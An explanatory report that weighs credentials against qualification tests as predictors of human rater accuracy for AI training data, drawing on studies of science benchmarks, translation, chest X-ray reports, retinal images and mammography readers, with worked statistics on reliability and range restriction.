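# Credentials or qualification tests: which better predicts how accurate a rater will be?

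## What does it mean to choose raters by credentials or by a test?

People label much of the data that developers use to train AI systems, and judge many of the answers those systems produce. A person paid to do this work is called a rater, annotator or labeler. Recruiters have to predict which applicants will be accurate, and they commonly do so by looking at credentials or giving a test. For example, a recruiter might need to choose 20 raters from 100 applicants for a project on medical questions. She can read the résumés and pick the 20 people with the best degrees, licences and careers, or she can give all 100 a test of 20 questions whose answers she already knows and pick the 20 highest scorers. The two lists will probably overlap without being identical. If she can measure accuracy, she could find out which list has the more accurate raters.

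### The work, and what counts as accurate

Raters mostly do one of three things. They label items by category, such as marking a retinal photograph as showing signs of glaucoma or a comment as abusive. They compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Or they score a single answer against a rubric, a written list of requirements with points for each. Developers then train a model to reproduce the labels, or to give more answers of the kind that raters preferred. The model learns the raters' errors too. Beck (2023) points out in *Quality aspects of annotated data* that a model that reproduces faulty data perfectly will still be wrong in use.

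Some rating work has no right answer. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a film review, a teacher's grade and a magistrate's sentence, where no later outcome settles whether the judgement was good. Agreement among judges is a poor substitute, because people may agree on a bad answer. Accuracy therefore has a clear meaning only for verifiable items, meaning questions or cases whose right answer someone can establish independently of the rater's opinion. Examples include a sum and a scan that a biopsy later confirmed. Comparisons can be verifiable too, as when one of two proofs contains an error, but nobody can check which of two condolence letters is warmer.

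Credentialed experts often write the answer key, the set of answers that count as correct. A rater with the same training may then score well partly by sharing the experts' habits and mistakes, which biases the comparison in favour of credentials.

Rater accuracy is the share of verifiable items that a rater would get right over a very large number of them. An employer sees only a sample. One way to collect it is to mix verifiable items, unmarked, into the paid work. These are called hidden check items, or often gold items. In *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed members of four medical-imaging teams, one of which used this method. That team caught a worker who was racing through the cases and marking nearly all of them as healthy. Because disease was rare in the set, the worker's overall accuracy was not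 dramatically lower than that of the others, and the team found the problem only by counting the diseased cases separately. A single accuracy figure can therefore mislead when most items have the same answer.

### Kinds of credential

A credential is a sign of competence that a recruiter can check without watching the person work. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how a layperson can choose between rival experts, explains that degrees, professional accreditation and work experience all reflect other experts' judgement that the person was competent. That helps a recruiter who knows no medicine and could not assess an applicant's answers herself. But she is relying on their judgement, and Goldman distinguishes being an expert, which requires a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions, from having the reputation of one. Larrick and Feiler,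 in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent, even eloquent, but has no link to performance.

A person either holds a licence or doesn't, but most other credentials vary by degree. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with life scientists and scored their qualifications from 0 (no higher education) to 7 (a relevant PhD). They also recorded years of experience (0 to 50) and number of publications (0 to 270). To measure standing among peers, they asked participants to rate one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would answer factual questions in the field. Years of experience correlated with these ratings in every workshop (0.49 to 0.84), so peer standing seems partly to duplicate the other credentials. In some workshops, participants barely knew each other and had only a brief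 self-introduction on which to base their ratings.

Labelling platforms also issue their own credentials. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gives some workers a "Masters" badge but doesn't publish clear criteria for it. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, tried the badge on two tasks with photographs of cattle. On the easy task, a yes-or-no question, the combined labels of badge holders were right 94.4% of the time, against 91.3% for unfiltered workers. On the harder task, with five possible labels, badge holders scored 52.8%, against 64.5% for unfiltered workers. Workers who had passed a seven-image test drawn from the harder task scored 76.1% on it. The filtered groups had only 16 to 26 members and the researchers wrote the answer key themselves, so the sizes of these gaps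 are not very reliable. Still, the reversal suggests that a credential may predict accuracy on one task but not on a similar one.

### Kinds of test

A qualification test is a set of items with verifiable answers that a candidate completes before being admitted to the work. These tests vary in how closely they resemble the work.

Tests of general aptitude are the most remote from the rating task itself. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) describes one for people who label emotion, in which they complete simple visual and auditory tasks with objective answers before they label any emotional material. Across 20 people, it predicted with 80% accuracy who would be a reliable labeler. But a reliable labeler isn't necessarily accurate, and emotion labels rarely have an answer key to check them against.

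Tests of subject knowledge, such as an exam on drug interactions for the medical project, are closer to the job. A sample of the work itself is closest. *QuALITY* (2021), a set of reading-comprehension questions on long texts, gave crowd workers a passage of about 3,000 words and ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, a worker had to answer nearly all the unambiguous questions correctly and spot at least one of the ambiguous ones. Of the 148 workers who finished, 45 passed. All 148 already had a kind of credential, since the task was open only to workers with more than 1,000 accepted assignments and an acceptance rate of at least 98%.

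Recruiters often combine types of screening. For *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-sounding AI answers are in 47 languages, raters from an outside vendor first took a quiz on the guidelines and then rated sample answers that the researchers had already rated. Anyone who scored below 80% was retrained. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test suite for AI tutoring systems, used both credentials and a test. It reports that all three PhD holders passed a ten-item work sample, as did six of seven undergraduates and 24 of 33 crowd workers. The groups cannot be ranked by these pass rates, because each group took a different version of the work sample and there were only three PhD holders.

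### How to tell whether a predictor works

Predictive validity is the correlation between a measure taken at selection and accuracy on the later work. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend. Suppose five applicants score 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 on the recruiter's test and she hires them all. A month later, she uses hidden check items to measure their accuracy, which is 70, 74, 72, 80 and 79% respectively. Higher scorers were mostly more accurate, though two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.87.

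Real selection methods fall far short of that. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises decades of research on hiring and puts tests of job knowledge at 0.40, work samples at 0.33, tests of general mental ability at 0.31 and years of experience at 0.07. For mental ability, studies from this century alone give 0.23. Degrees are not in the list of predictors. The figures are averages over many settings, and in roughly one setting in ten a job-knowledge test falls below 0.23. They are also for overall job performance, which can include teamwork and good citizenship. Those matter little when somebody is labelling scans alone, so the figures are only a rough guide to what is plausible for raters.

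A test can fail to predict because its scores are mostly luck. Test reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. If the 100 applicants would average 70% over thousands of items, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 percentage points, their real differences amount to a standard deviation of 2 items on a 20-item test. But an applicant whose true rate is 70% may get 12 right on one version and 16 on the next, and this luck also has a standard deviation of about 2 items. The squares of the two standard deviations add up to the total variation, so real differences account for about 4 out of 8, a reliability of about 0.5. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for testing, likewise counts random changes in score between versions as error. This error matters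 less on longer tests. On a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight, someone whose true rate is 70% still passes about 38% of the time.

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when everyone studied is already similar on the predictor. Say that test scores correlate 0.50 with accuracy among all 100 applicants. The recruiter hires the top 20 and later checks whether the test worked by correlating score with accuracy among those 20. If scores and accuracy follow a bell curve, she should expect about 0.26. The standard formula is

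r(hired) = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

where r is the correlation in the whole pool and u is the spread of test scores among the hired divided by the spread among all applicants, here about 0.47. The test is as good as it ever was, but the low scorers who would have shown its worth are missing. The medical-imaging teams that Freeman and colleagues interviewed offer an extreme case: they had raters retake the onboarding test until everyone scored 100%. That is sensible as training, but a score that is identical for everybody cannot correlate with anything.

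Credentials also become less useful for telling raters apart when everyone in a group has similar ones. In two of the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, qualifications had almost no correlation with peer ratings (0.06 and 0.02), compared with 0.56 and 0.49 in two others. They attribute this to everyone in the first two having a relevant postgraduate degree, so participants could not use qualifications to rank each other. That may not be the full explanation, since the correlations were also weak in the remaining two workshops (0.20 and 0.07), and the paper does not explain those in the same way.

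Sackett and colleagues argue that their field has been far too free in running the formula backwards to scale up weak correlations found among working staff. About 80% of the studies in the reviews tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had usually hired on other grounds, so there was little restriction to correct for. They estimate a correlation of 0.33 for work samples, compared with 0.54 in the classic 1998 review. Critics reply that restriction can matter in such studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can when the employer hired on something very close to the test and took a tenth of the applicants or fewer, but they think few studies fit that description. A weak correlation among working raters is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the employer chose them.

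### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Credentials raise two questions about accuracy. The first is whether people with a credential are more accurate than people without it. The second is whether, among people who hold it, a higher degree, a longer career or a better reputation goes with higher accuracy. Goldman illustrates the first with a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, where it plainly matters whether the speaker is a professor of mathematics or a nine-year-old. His main concern is the second, where two apparent experts contradict each other and credentials are a much less obvious guide.

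As an invented example, suppose 50 of the 100 applicants hold a medical licence. Licensed applicants average 77% accuracy and unlicensed ones 63%, with a standard deviation of 7 points within each group. Each group's average is 7 points from the overall average of 70%, so the difference between the groups contributes 7² = 49 to the variance, and the differences within them contribute another 49. The licence therefore accounts for half the variance, so its correlation with accuracy is √0.5, or about 0.71, which is high for a hiring criterion.

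She then discards the 50 without a licence. Everyone left has one, so it can't help her predict who will be more accurate, and she turns to years in practice. If the more experienced half average 77.5% and the less experienced half 76.5%, the correlation is 0.07. The licensed applicants still differ a good deal in accuracy. If their scores follow a bell curve, about one in six falls below 70% and one in six above 84%, but she can barely tell from their résumés which applicants those are. Medical credentials could therefore be called an excellent predictor across all 100 people and a nearly worthless one among the 50 with a licence.

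Research on raters does not always distinguish choosing them by credentials from choosing them by a test. Beck notes that suitability for a task is a matter of degree, but that researchers mostly sort raters into laypeople and experts, and that few studies have looked at the effect of education. This sorting can hide differences among experts. In an anecdote from Freeman and colleagues, the most accurate worker on a project grading glaucoma risk was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. A clinician on the team thought that specialists relied on intuition and skipped the guidelines.

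Which comparison matters to a recruiter depends on her candidate pool, the people she could choose from. If she posts an open call on a crowdsourcing site, most candidates will have no licence, so she needs to know how licence holders and non-holders differ in accuracy. If she writes only to radiologists, that difference is irrelevant, and she needs a way to tell which radiologists are more accurate. A test might do this, but only if the items are hard enough. If every radiologist scores 20 out of 20, she learns no more from the test than she did from the licence.

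## Are credentialed raters more accurate than raters without credentials?

Specialists do far better than outsiders on hard questions in their own field, even when the outsiders can search the web. The gap is smaller, and sometimes disappears, when the task is to read a report or look at a picture. However, several of the studies are biased towards the specialists because other specialists wrote the answer key.

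### Science questions

GPQA, released in November 2023, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with PhDs wrote the questions so that people could not find the answers by searching the web. According to Steel.dev's public registry of AI benchmarks, people with a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with at least 30 minutes of unrestricted web access.

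The outsiders did worse than 34% suggests. Each question has four options, so someone who guesses every time will get about 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, the share they really know is

(score − 0.25) / 0.75

which comes to 53% for the PhD holders and 12% for the outsiders.

Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that is a poor guide to how much a PhD improves accuracy. Vals AI, a company that tests models, explains that expert checkers answered these questions correctly and few outsiders did, so the selection itself creates part of the gap. Published figures for experts' accuracy on this subset also differ. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65%, while UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* gives 69.7%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes recruiting PhD holders to answer the Diamond questions, and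 the higher figure may be theirs. If so, these PhD holders missed about three in ten questions that other experts had answered correctly.

A rater who is more accurate than other people may still be less accurate than the model whose answers she judges. Two years after GPQA appeared, OpenAI reported 92% for its model GPT-5.2, compared with an expert baseline of 70%. A PhD holder with 70% accuracy might mark such a model's answers by comparing them with her own. When they disagree and one of them is right, the model will be right more often.

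People without specialist knowledge had trouble improving on the answers of even much weaker, older models. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants saw an AI's answer to a multiple-choice question and then gave their own. They kept the AI's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's original answers had been right 39% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and no specialists took part for comparison.

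### Virologists on virology

Credentialed experts can also score poorly in absolute terms. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, including troubleshooting failed experiments. eWeek reports that the test-takers had a PhD in virology or were working on one. They averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas, with internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score as 21.1%, and 52% for the model it describes. It adds that a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert on a companion test about human pathogens.

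These scores are low partly because of the marking. A question can have several correct options, and a candidate gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set. In an invented example, each question has five statements that the candidate must accept or reject. A virologist who has a 74% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, gets a whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Someone with a 55% chance, slightly better than guessing, does so about 5% of the time. The virologist's score is more than four times as high under this marking, but only about a third higher if each statement is marked separately. Neither way of marking is wrong, but a recruiter who wants raters to check individual claims should look at accuracy on individual claims.

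There is no separate figure for outsiders on the same questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with ordinary internet access were right about 5% of the time, but that is an average over several biology tests, only one of which is the virology test. The result suggests that training matters a lot here, but the difference between 5% and 22% doesn't measure how much.

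### Translations

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared how professional translators and crowd workers rated translations of news texts from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. For each language pair, the researchers used ten translations of the same texts. People had written three of the German translations and two of the English ones (from Chinese), and machines had produced the rest. Both groups of raters scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6. The researchers checked these scores against the work of six other professionals per language pair, who marked every error they found. A major error usually counted for 5 points and a minor one for 1.

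Ten versions make 45 pairs, and the published averages show how often each group preferred the same version as the key:

| Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |
| Crowd workers | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |

The crowd was nearly as good as the professionals on German but did little better than chance on Chinese, where chance would give 22 or 23. The crowd's favourite English version was a machine translation that ranked seventh in the key.

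The competition had also collected its own English-to-German ratings from a mix of researchers and translators. These ratings agreed with the key on only 29 of the 45 pairs, fewer than the crowd workers' ratings did, even though the researchers and translators had better credentials. But they used a scale from 0 to 100, rated different documents for different systems and covered less than half of the segments, so the procedure may matter as much as the raters' qualifications.

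Freitag and colleagues also had professionals write the key, but used a separate group for it. Both groups consistently ranked the human translations first. That could be because people still translated better than machines in 2020, or because professionals prefer the way their colleagues write. The second explanation is less likely because the professionals still ranked one German version above every machine translation after linguists had deliberately reworded it as far as possible from the usual phrasing.

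The agreement of 44 out of 45 also comes from averaging well over a thousand segments. On single segments, the rank correlation between the two groups of professionals was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. One professional's rating of a single segment is therefore much less dependable than you would expect from the table.

Crowd workers seem to err mostly by being too lenient. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine output higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little of it. The researchers who ran the comparison thought that people without translation training don't notice subtle differences. Such leniency can affect claims about the quality of machine translation. In 2018, a research team announced that machine translation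 from Chinese to English had matched human quality, but *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that the team relied on bilingual crowd workers and said almost nothing about their expertise.

Some of the crowd's errors may be due to carelessness. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that crowd workers supplied 487,674 judgments for the 2019 competition, but only 224,046 came from workers who passed quality control. A recruiter who compares professionals with an unfiltered crowd is partly measuring how carefully each group works.

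### X-ray reports

Radiologists write reports for other doctors, so reading one takes general medical knowledge but not necessarily the ability to interpret an X-ray. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023) gave 200 reports to six people, who labelled each finding mentioned in them as present or absent. Three senior radiologists with at least 14 years of specialised training labelled the same reports, and a label counted as correct if two of the three agreed on it.

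The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure how well a rater's labels match the key. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Rater | Experience | Findings present | Findings absent | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate radiologist | 6 years | 0.77 | 0.92 | 98 |
| Novice radiologist | 2 years | 0.71 | 0.88 | 76 |
| Medical student | final year | 0.71 | 0.88 | 146 |
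| Novice radiographer | 3 years | 0.65 | 0.88 | 135 |
| Physician outside radiology | 7 years | 0.64 | 0.77 | 99 |
| Experienced radiographer | 15 years | 0.57 | 0.64 | 232 |

The student tied with the novice radiologist and beat a qualified physician. A recruiter who required a medical degree would have turned down the student and hired the physician. But the student took almost twice as long as the novice radiologist, so would cost more at equal hourly pay. The slowest person had the lowest scores, so extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy.

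Li and colleagues suspect that experienced staff from other specialities label only what they would normally find relevant, while people still in training follow new instructions more readily. They didn't test this explanation. The study had only one person at each level of training, so the physician may have been unusually careless or the student unusually good. Still, the result shows that a person without a degree can match a junior specialist on this task, even when specialists write the answer key.

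Combining raters' labels also made up for some lack of training. Li and colleagues counted each person's labels that had no counterpart in the key, and found between 201 and 234 per person. The count fell to 162 when they kept only labels chosen by at least three of the five people other than the intermediate radiologist. None of those five had worked in radiology as a doctor for more than two years, so a developer who can collect several labels per item may not need a specialist to provide each label.

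### Medical images

In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge from photographs whether retinas were healthy. Two clinicians and two senior graders had chosen the photographs together and agreed on the answers. Workers could practise on 16 images with feedback before labelling the other 84, of which 24 showed healthy retinas.

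The researchers ran the task with three groups: 25 workers without Amazon's "Masters" badge, 19 badge holders, and 20 workers without the badge who had to score at least 80% on the practice images before continuing. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a group's labels rank a randomly chosen diseased image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Badge holders reached 0.89, workers with neither the badge nor the 80% requirement reached 0.93, and workers who had to meet the requirement reached 0.94.

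These numbers give no reason to pay extra for badge holders, but they don't show that badge holders are worse. Mitry and colleagues also say that badge holders had higher raw accuracy, at 64% compared with 55–57%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that all workers together recognised 87% of diseased images and 71% of healthy ones, which implies that about 82% of their labels were right. Given this inconsistency and the mixed results for the same badge on photographs of cattle, the badge's value for image work is very uncertain.

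The group with compulsory training had the highest AUC but also became too quick to classify healthy images as diseased. The majority of its members was right on only 15 of the 24 healthy images, whereas the majority in each of the other two groups was right on at least 90% of them. The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures only how well a group ranks the images, not where it sets the threshold between healthy and diseased. A developer using these labels as training data would have to correct the threshold, or the model would learn to classify healthy eyes as diseased.

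No clinician took the test, so the study cannot show whether clinicians would have done better. It measures only how closely untrained workers can reproduce clinicians' answers on images that experts had agreed on.

Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, asked both dermatologists and users of a labelling app whether each of six features, such as dots or blood vessels, was present in 248 magnified images of skin lesions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was typically between 0.39 and 0.80 for pairs of app users, depending on the feature, and between 0.44 and 0.79 for pairs of dermatologists. App users' agreement with the majority opinion of five dermatologists was between 0.71 and 0.84.

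The crowd was not entirely untrained. Of the 190 users who stated their occupation, 23 were physicians and 72 were medical students, so half had at least some medical education. Kentley and colleagues also discarded the answers of anyone who got less than 83% right on images with known answers. The dermatologists did not have to pass this check, so the study compared a tested crowd with untested specialists. The result supports using a test at least as much as it supports doing without credentials. The answer key was again expert opinion, because a biopsy cannot show whether a lesion has dots.

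### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The gap in accuracy depends a great deal on whether raters without credentials can look up what they need. Web access barely helped them on GPQA, whose questions were meant to be hard to answer by searching. AI assistants help more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on some tests brought them close to human experts or above them. But a rater who relies on an assistant may add little of her own. *ChatBench* (2025) had online workers answer questions alone and then with a chatbot. In 63 of the 66 cases where a worker changed a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer was the chatbot's. A developer who hires people to catch a model's mistakes gains little from raters who copy their answers from a similar model.

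Some knowledge can be taught quickly, though the knowledge required for a physics doctorate cannot. Kentley and colleagues cite a project in which students in South Korea learned to recognise malaria-infected blood cells about as accurately as experts after three hours of training. In an earlier study with the same retinal photographs but no practice images, Mitry and colleagues obtained an AUC of only about 0.70. Practice may not account for the whole improvement, because after each image the new website also showed workers what most other users had marked.

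Finer distinctions make a task harder to teach. Mitry and colleagues describe a study of diabetic eye disease in which the share of correct answers fell from 81% to 50% when workers had to choose among four categories instead of two. Some of that drop is due to the lower chance of guessing correctly among four categories, but after the same kind of correction for guessing as for GPQA, the share of images that workers recognised still fell from 62% to 33%. An untrained crowd that can separate healthy eyes from diseased ones may therefore be unable to grade the disease.

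Working conditions can also create or hide a gap. Mitry and colleagues paid every group 5 cents per image but ran the groups one after another. Workers without the badge finished in two days, and badge holders took 13. In the translation study, the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one. Having fewer ratings could explain some of the crowd's trouble with Chinese. Freitag and colleagues estimate that even professionals who mark every error would need to give about 3,720 ratings per system to rank Chinese-to-English systems reliably, compared with 951 for English to German. By the professionals' standard, the crowd's 2,000 ratings per system were too few for Chinese, but its 1,418 were enough for German.

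Rewarding correct answers probably improves accuracy only slightly, at least for simple tasks. *ChatBench* first paid workers a flat $5 for answering mathematics questions, then added a reward for correct answers in a second trial. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons. The effect may be larger for specialists facing long and tedious questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that a poorly motivated human group can produce an artificially low score. It asks developers to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. Without those details, a recruiter can't tell whether virologists who score 22% lack the knowledge or gave up early.

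## Among credentialed raters, are the more senior and better qualified more accurate?

Among people who already hold a credential, seniority predicts accuracy only weakly, mainly because those with very little practice are less accurate. Radiologists who read fewer than about 20 mammograms a week are less accurate than their colleagues, but above that level a larger caseload makes little difference. Life scientists with high ratings from their peers answered factual questions slightly better than the rest, though chance could explain the difference.

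### Life scientists and their reputations

Burgman and colleagues, whose workshops showed how closely peer standing follows years of experience, also tested whether people with higher standing were more accurate. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and plant health. After rating one another, they answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, depending on the workshop. Each answer was a number, such as a quantity or a probability, and some of the correct answers came from unpublished experimental results. Participants answered privately, discussed everyone's answers as a group and then answered again in private.

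The researchers measured error as the average distance between a person's best guesses and the true values, rescaled so that each question counted about equally. They then correlated each person's error with the average rating their peers had given them. A negative correlation means that highly rated people were more accurate.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
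|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them.

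That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the risk analysts' second-round result fell just short. If the true correlation were 0.3, a workshop of 20 people would produce a significant result only about one time in four. A non-significant result in one workshop is therefore weak evidence that status doesn't matter.

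Overall, the results tend to favour the high-status experts. Nine of the 12 correlations are negative, which is the direction that favours high status, and the average weighted by group size is −0.18 in both rounds. If the true correlation is the same in every workshop, a rough 95% confidence interval for each round is about −0.37 to zero. The two rounds aren't independent evidence, because the same people answered the same questions in both.

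Five to ten questions also measure a person's accuracy badly, and this weakens any correlation with it. If peer ratings contain little random error, which is plausible because they average the opinions of a dozen or more colleagues, the effect is

observed r = true r × √reliability

where reliability is that of the accuracy score. The recruiter's 20-question test had a reliability of about 0.5, and eight questions of the same kind would have a reliability of about 0.3. If the workshop questions were no better, an observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true one of 0.18 / √0.3, or about 0.33. That is about as high as the estimate for work samples in hiring. The real reliability is unknown, and it may be higher, since a numerical estimate carries more information than an answer that is simply right or wrong. In that case the correction would be smaller.

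Peer standing may therefore be useless for predicting long-run accuracy, or moderately useful, but the workshops make it unlikely that it is an almost perfect guide. Participants still behaved as though it were a good one. Their ratings of themselves correlated between 0.68 and 0.94 with the ratings others gave them, and even strangers broadly agreed on who the leading experts were.

The evidence on degrees, years and publications is even less direct. Burgman and colleagues correlated these credentials with peer ratings, and peer ratings with error, but did not publish correlations between the credentials and error, so years of experience could predict accuracy better or worse than peer ratings do. They also cite research in which experts outperformed novices on problems of middling difficulty but not on relatively simple or complex ones. If the workshop questions were too hard for anyone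 to estimate well, senior scientists had little chance to outperform junior ones.

The average of a group's answers after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the most highly rated person in the group. Among the risk analysts, that person came second and slightly beat the average. But averaging cancels out individual errors, so it can beat even an expert who is better than everyone else in the group. The comparison also seems to use the expert's answers from before the discussion and the group's from after it, and discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. The result gives developers a reason to combine several experts' answers, regardless of whether status predicts accuracy.

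The workshops also don't show that a test would have picked better people. To show that, participants who were accurate on some questions would have to be accurate on others too. Burgman and colleagues say that each group had at least one consistently accurate member, but with so few questions, someone in a group of 20 may look consistent by luck. They also found that experts tolerate testing better than a recruiter might expect, as only one of 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

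### Radiologists reading mammograms

Mammograms provide better evidence because the answer key doesn't depend on what other radiologists think of the image. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and later screening can show that a woman was healthy. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* (Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used results from 905 radiologists and breast physicians, mostly working in Australia and New Zealand. Each read a set of 60 cases, 20 of them with biopsy-proven cancer, and rated every case on a five-point scale from normal to malignant. The table gives their average AUC, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

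| Mammograms read per week | Readers | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.70 |
| Fewer than 20 | 261 | 0.78 |
| 20–50 | 72 | 0.84 |
| 51–100 | 113 | 0.85 |
| 101–150 | 122 | 0.86 |
| 151–200 | 167 | 0.85 |
| More than 200 | 157 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement comes before readers reach 20–50 mammograms a week. Combining these averages with the published spread within each group shows that weekly volume accounts for about 19% of the variance in AUC (a correlation of about 0.43). Among readers who see at least 20 a week, it accounts for only about 2% (a correlation of 0.14). A recruiter could usefully turn away radiologists who hardly ever read mammograms, but would gain little by choosing those who read 200 a week over those who read 60.

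Accuracy also levels off with years of experience. Readers with less than three years had an average AUC of 0.79, those with three to ten years 0.83 and those with 10 to 18 years 0.86, while the most experienced quarter averaged 0.85. Readers who had completed a fellowship, a period of specialist training after qualifying, averaged 0.85, compared with 0.82 for those who hadn't. Readers within each group vary so much that if you picked one at random from each, the one with the fellowship would have the higher AUC only about 60% of the time.

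Some of these gaps may come from the cases rather than the readers, because each workshop used only one of nine case sets, which varied in difficulty. After Gandomkar and colleagues adjusted for readers' other characteristics, each step up a seven-level scale of weekly volume was associated with 38% higher odds of an above-median AUC, and each extra year of experience with 3% higher odds. It isn't clear whether practice made these readers better or whether weaker readers gave up the work, but a recruiter could use volume and experience to predict accuracy in either case.

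Several credentials together predicted accuracy better than volume alone. Gandomkar and colleagues built a model that used the difficulty of the case set and all the reader characteristics except gender. Given one reader from the top half and one from the bottom half, it identified the top-half reader 78% of the time, compared with 68% for a model that used only volume and difficulty. The full model's predictions correlated 0.60 with readers' actual AUC. That is high by the standards of hiring research, but it partly reflects which cases each person read.

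The levelling off may explain why earlier studies of volume disagreed. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) had 28 radiologists in Spain read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Among the 21 who read mammograms routinely, those who read more than 5,000 a year were no more accurate overall than the others (odds ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.25). Having more than ten years of experience made no significant difference either. But even the least busy of these 21 read 1,890 a year, or about 36 a week, which is past the point where volume mattered much in the larger study.

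The other seven radiologists rarely read mammograms or were still in training. They recognised about the same share of cancers as the routine readers (84% against 85%) but correctly cleared a smaller share of healthy women (56% against 66%).

Larger datasets from routine practice also show that the number of mammograms a radiologist reads has a limited effect. *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists*, by Barlow, Chi and colleagues, linked 469,512 mammograms read by 124 radiologists to later cancer diagnoses. Molins and colleagues cite it as finding that volume was not an important factor. Contemporary OB/GYN describes a study of 120 American radiologists who caught 85.2% of cancers on average. That share did not vary significantly with volume, though busier readers raised fewer false alarms.

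*Reading volume affects mammography performance* (Yee) reports a threshold of about 1,000 mammograms a year, or close to 20 a week, below which radiologists may be less accurate. The two results agree but are not fully independent, because researchers at the University of Sydney produced both. Still, they suggest that official minimums for readers vary more than the evidence warrants. The United States requires 960 readings every two years, Australia 2,000 a year and European countries 5,000 a year. The American minimum is low enough to admit readers with too little practice, while raising the minimum from 2,000 to 5,000 probably adds little accuracy.

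More senior raters sometimes differ from junior ones in their threshold for flagging a possible cancer, but not in skill. In the Spanish study, radiologists over 45 caught 81% of cancers and cleared 68% of healthy women, while younger ones caught 90% and cleared 58%. After adjustment for other characteristics, the two age groups had the same overall accuracy. Radiologists who spent more than a quarter of their time on breast imaging caught more cancers than the rest (86% against 78%) but cleared fewer healthy women (65% against 70%). Developers could therefore pick different groups as the more expert, depending on whether they want few missed cancers or few false alarms.

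Smaller studies have mixed results. In the pilot *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists with up to ten years in their job caught 72% of cancers, while trainees caught 53%. But radiologists who read no more than 20 cases a week correctly cleared 75% of healthy women, compared with 59% for those who read 101 to 200. In *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023) tested 22 British radiographers who interpret mammograms. They found that weekly volume, years in the role and breast specialism all had significant effects on the share of cancers caught, but the size of those effects is very uncertain because the study was so small.

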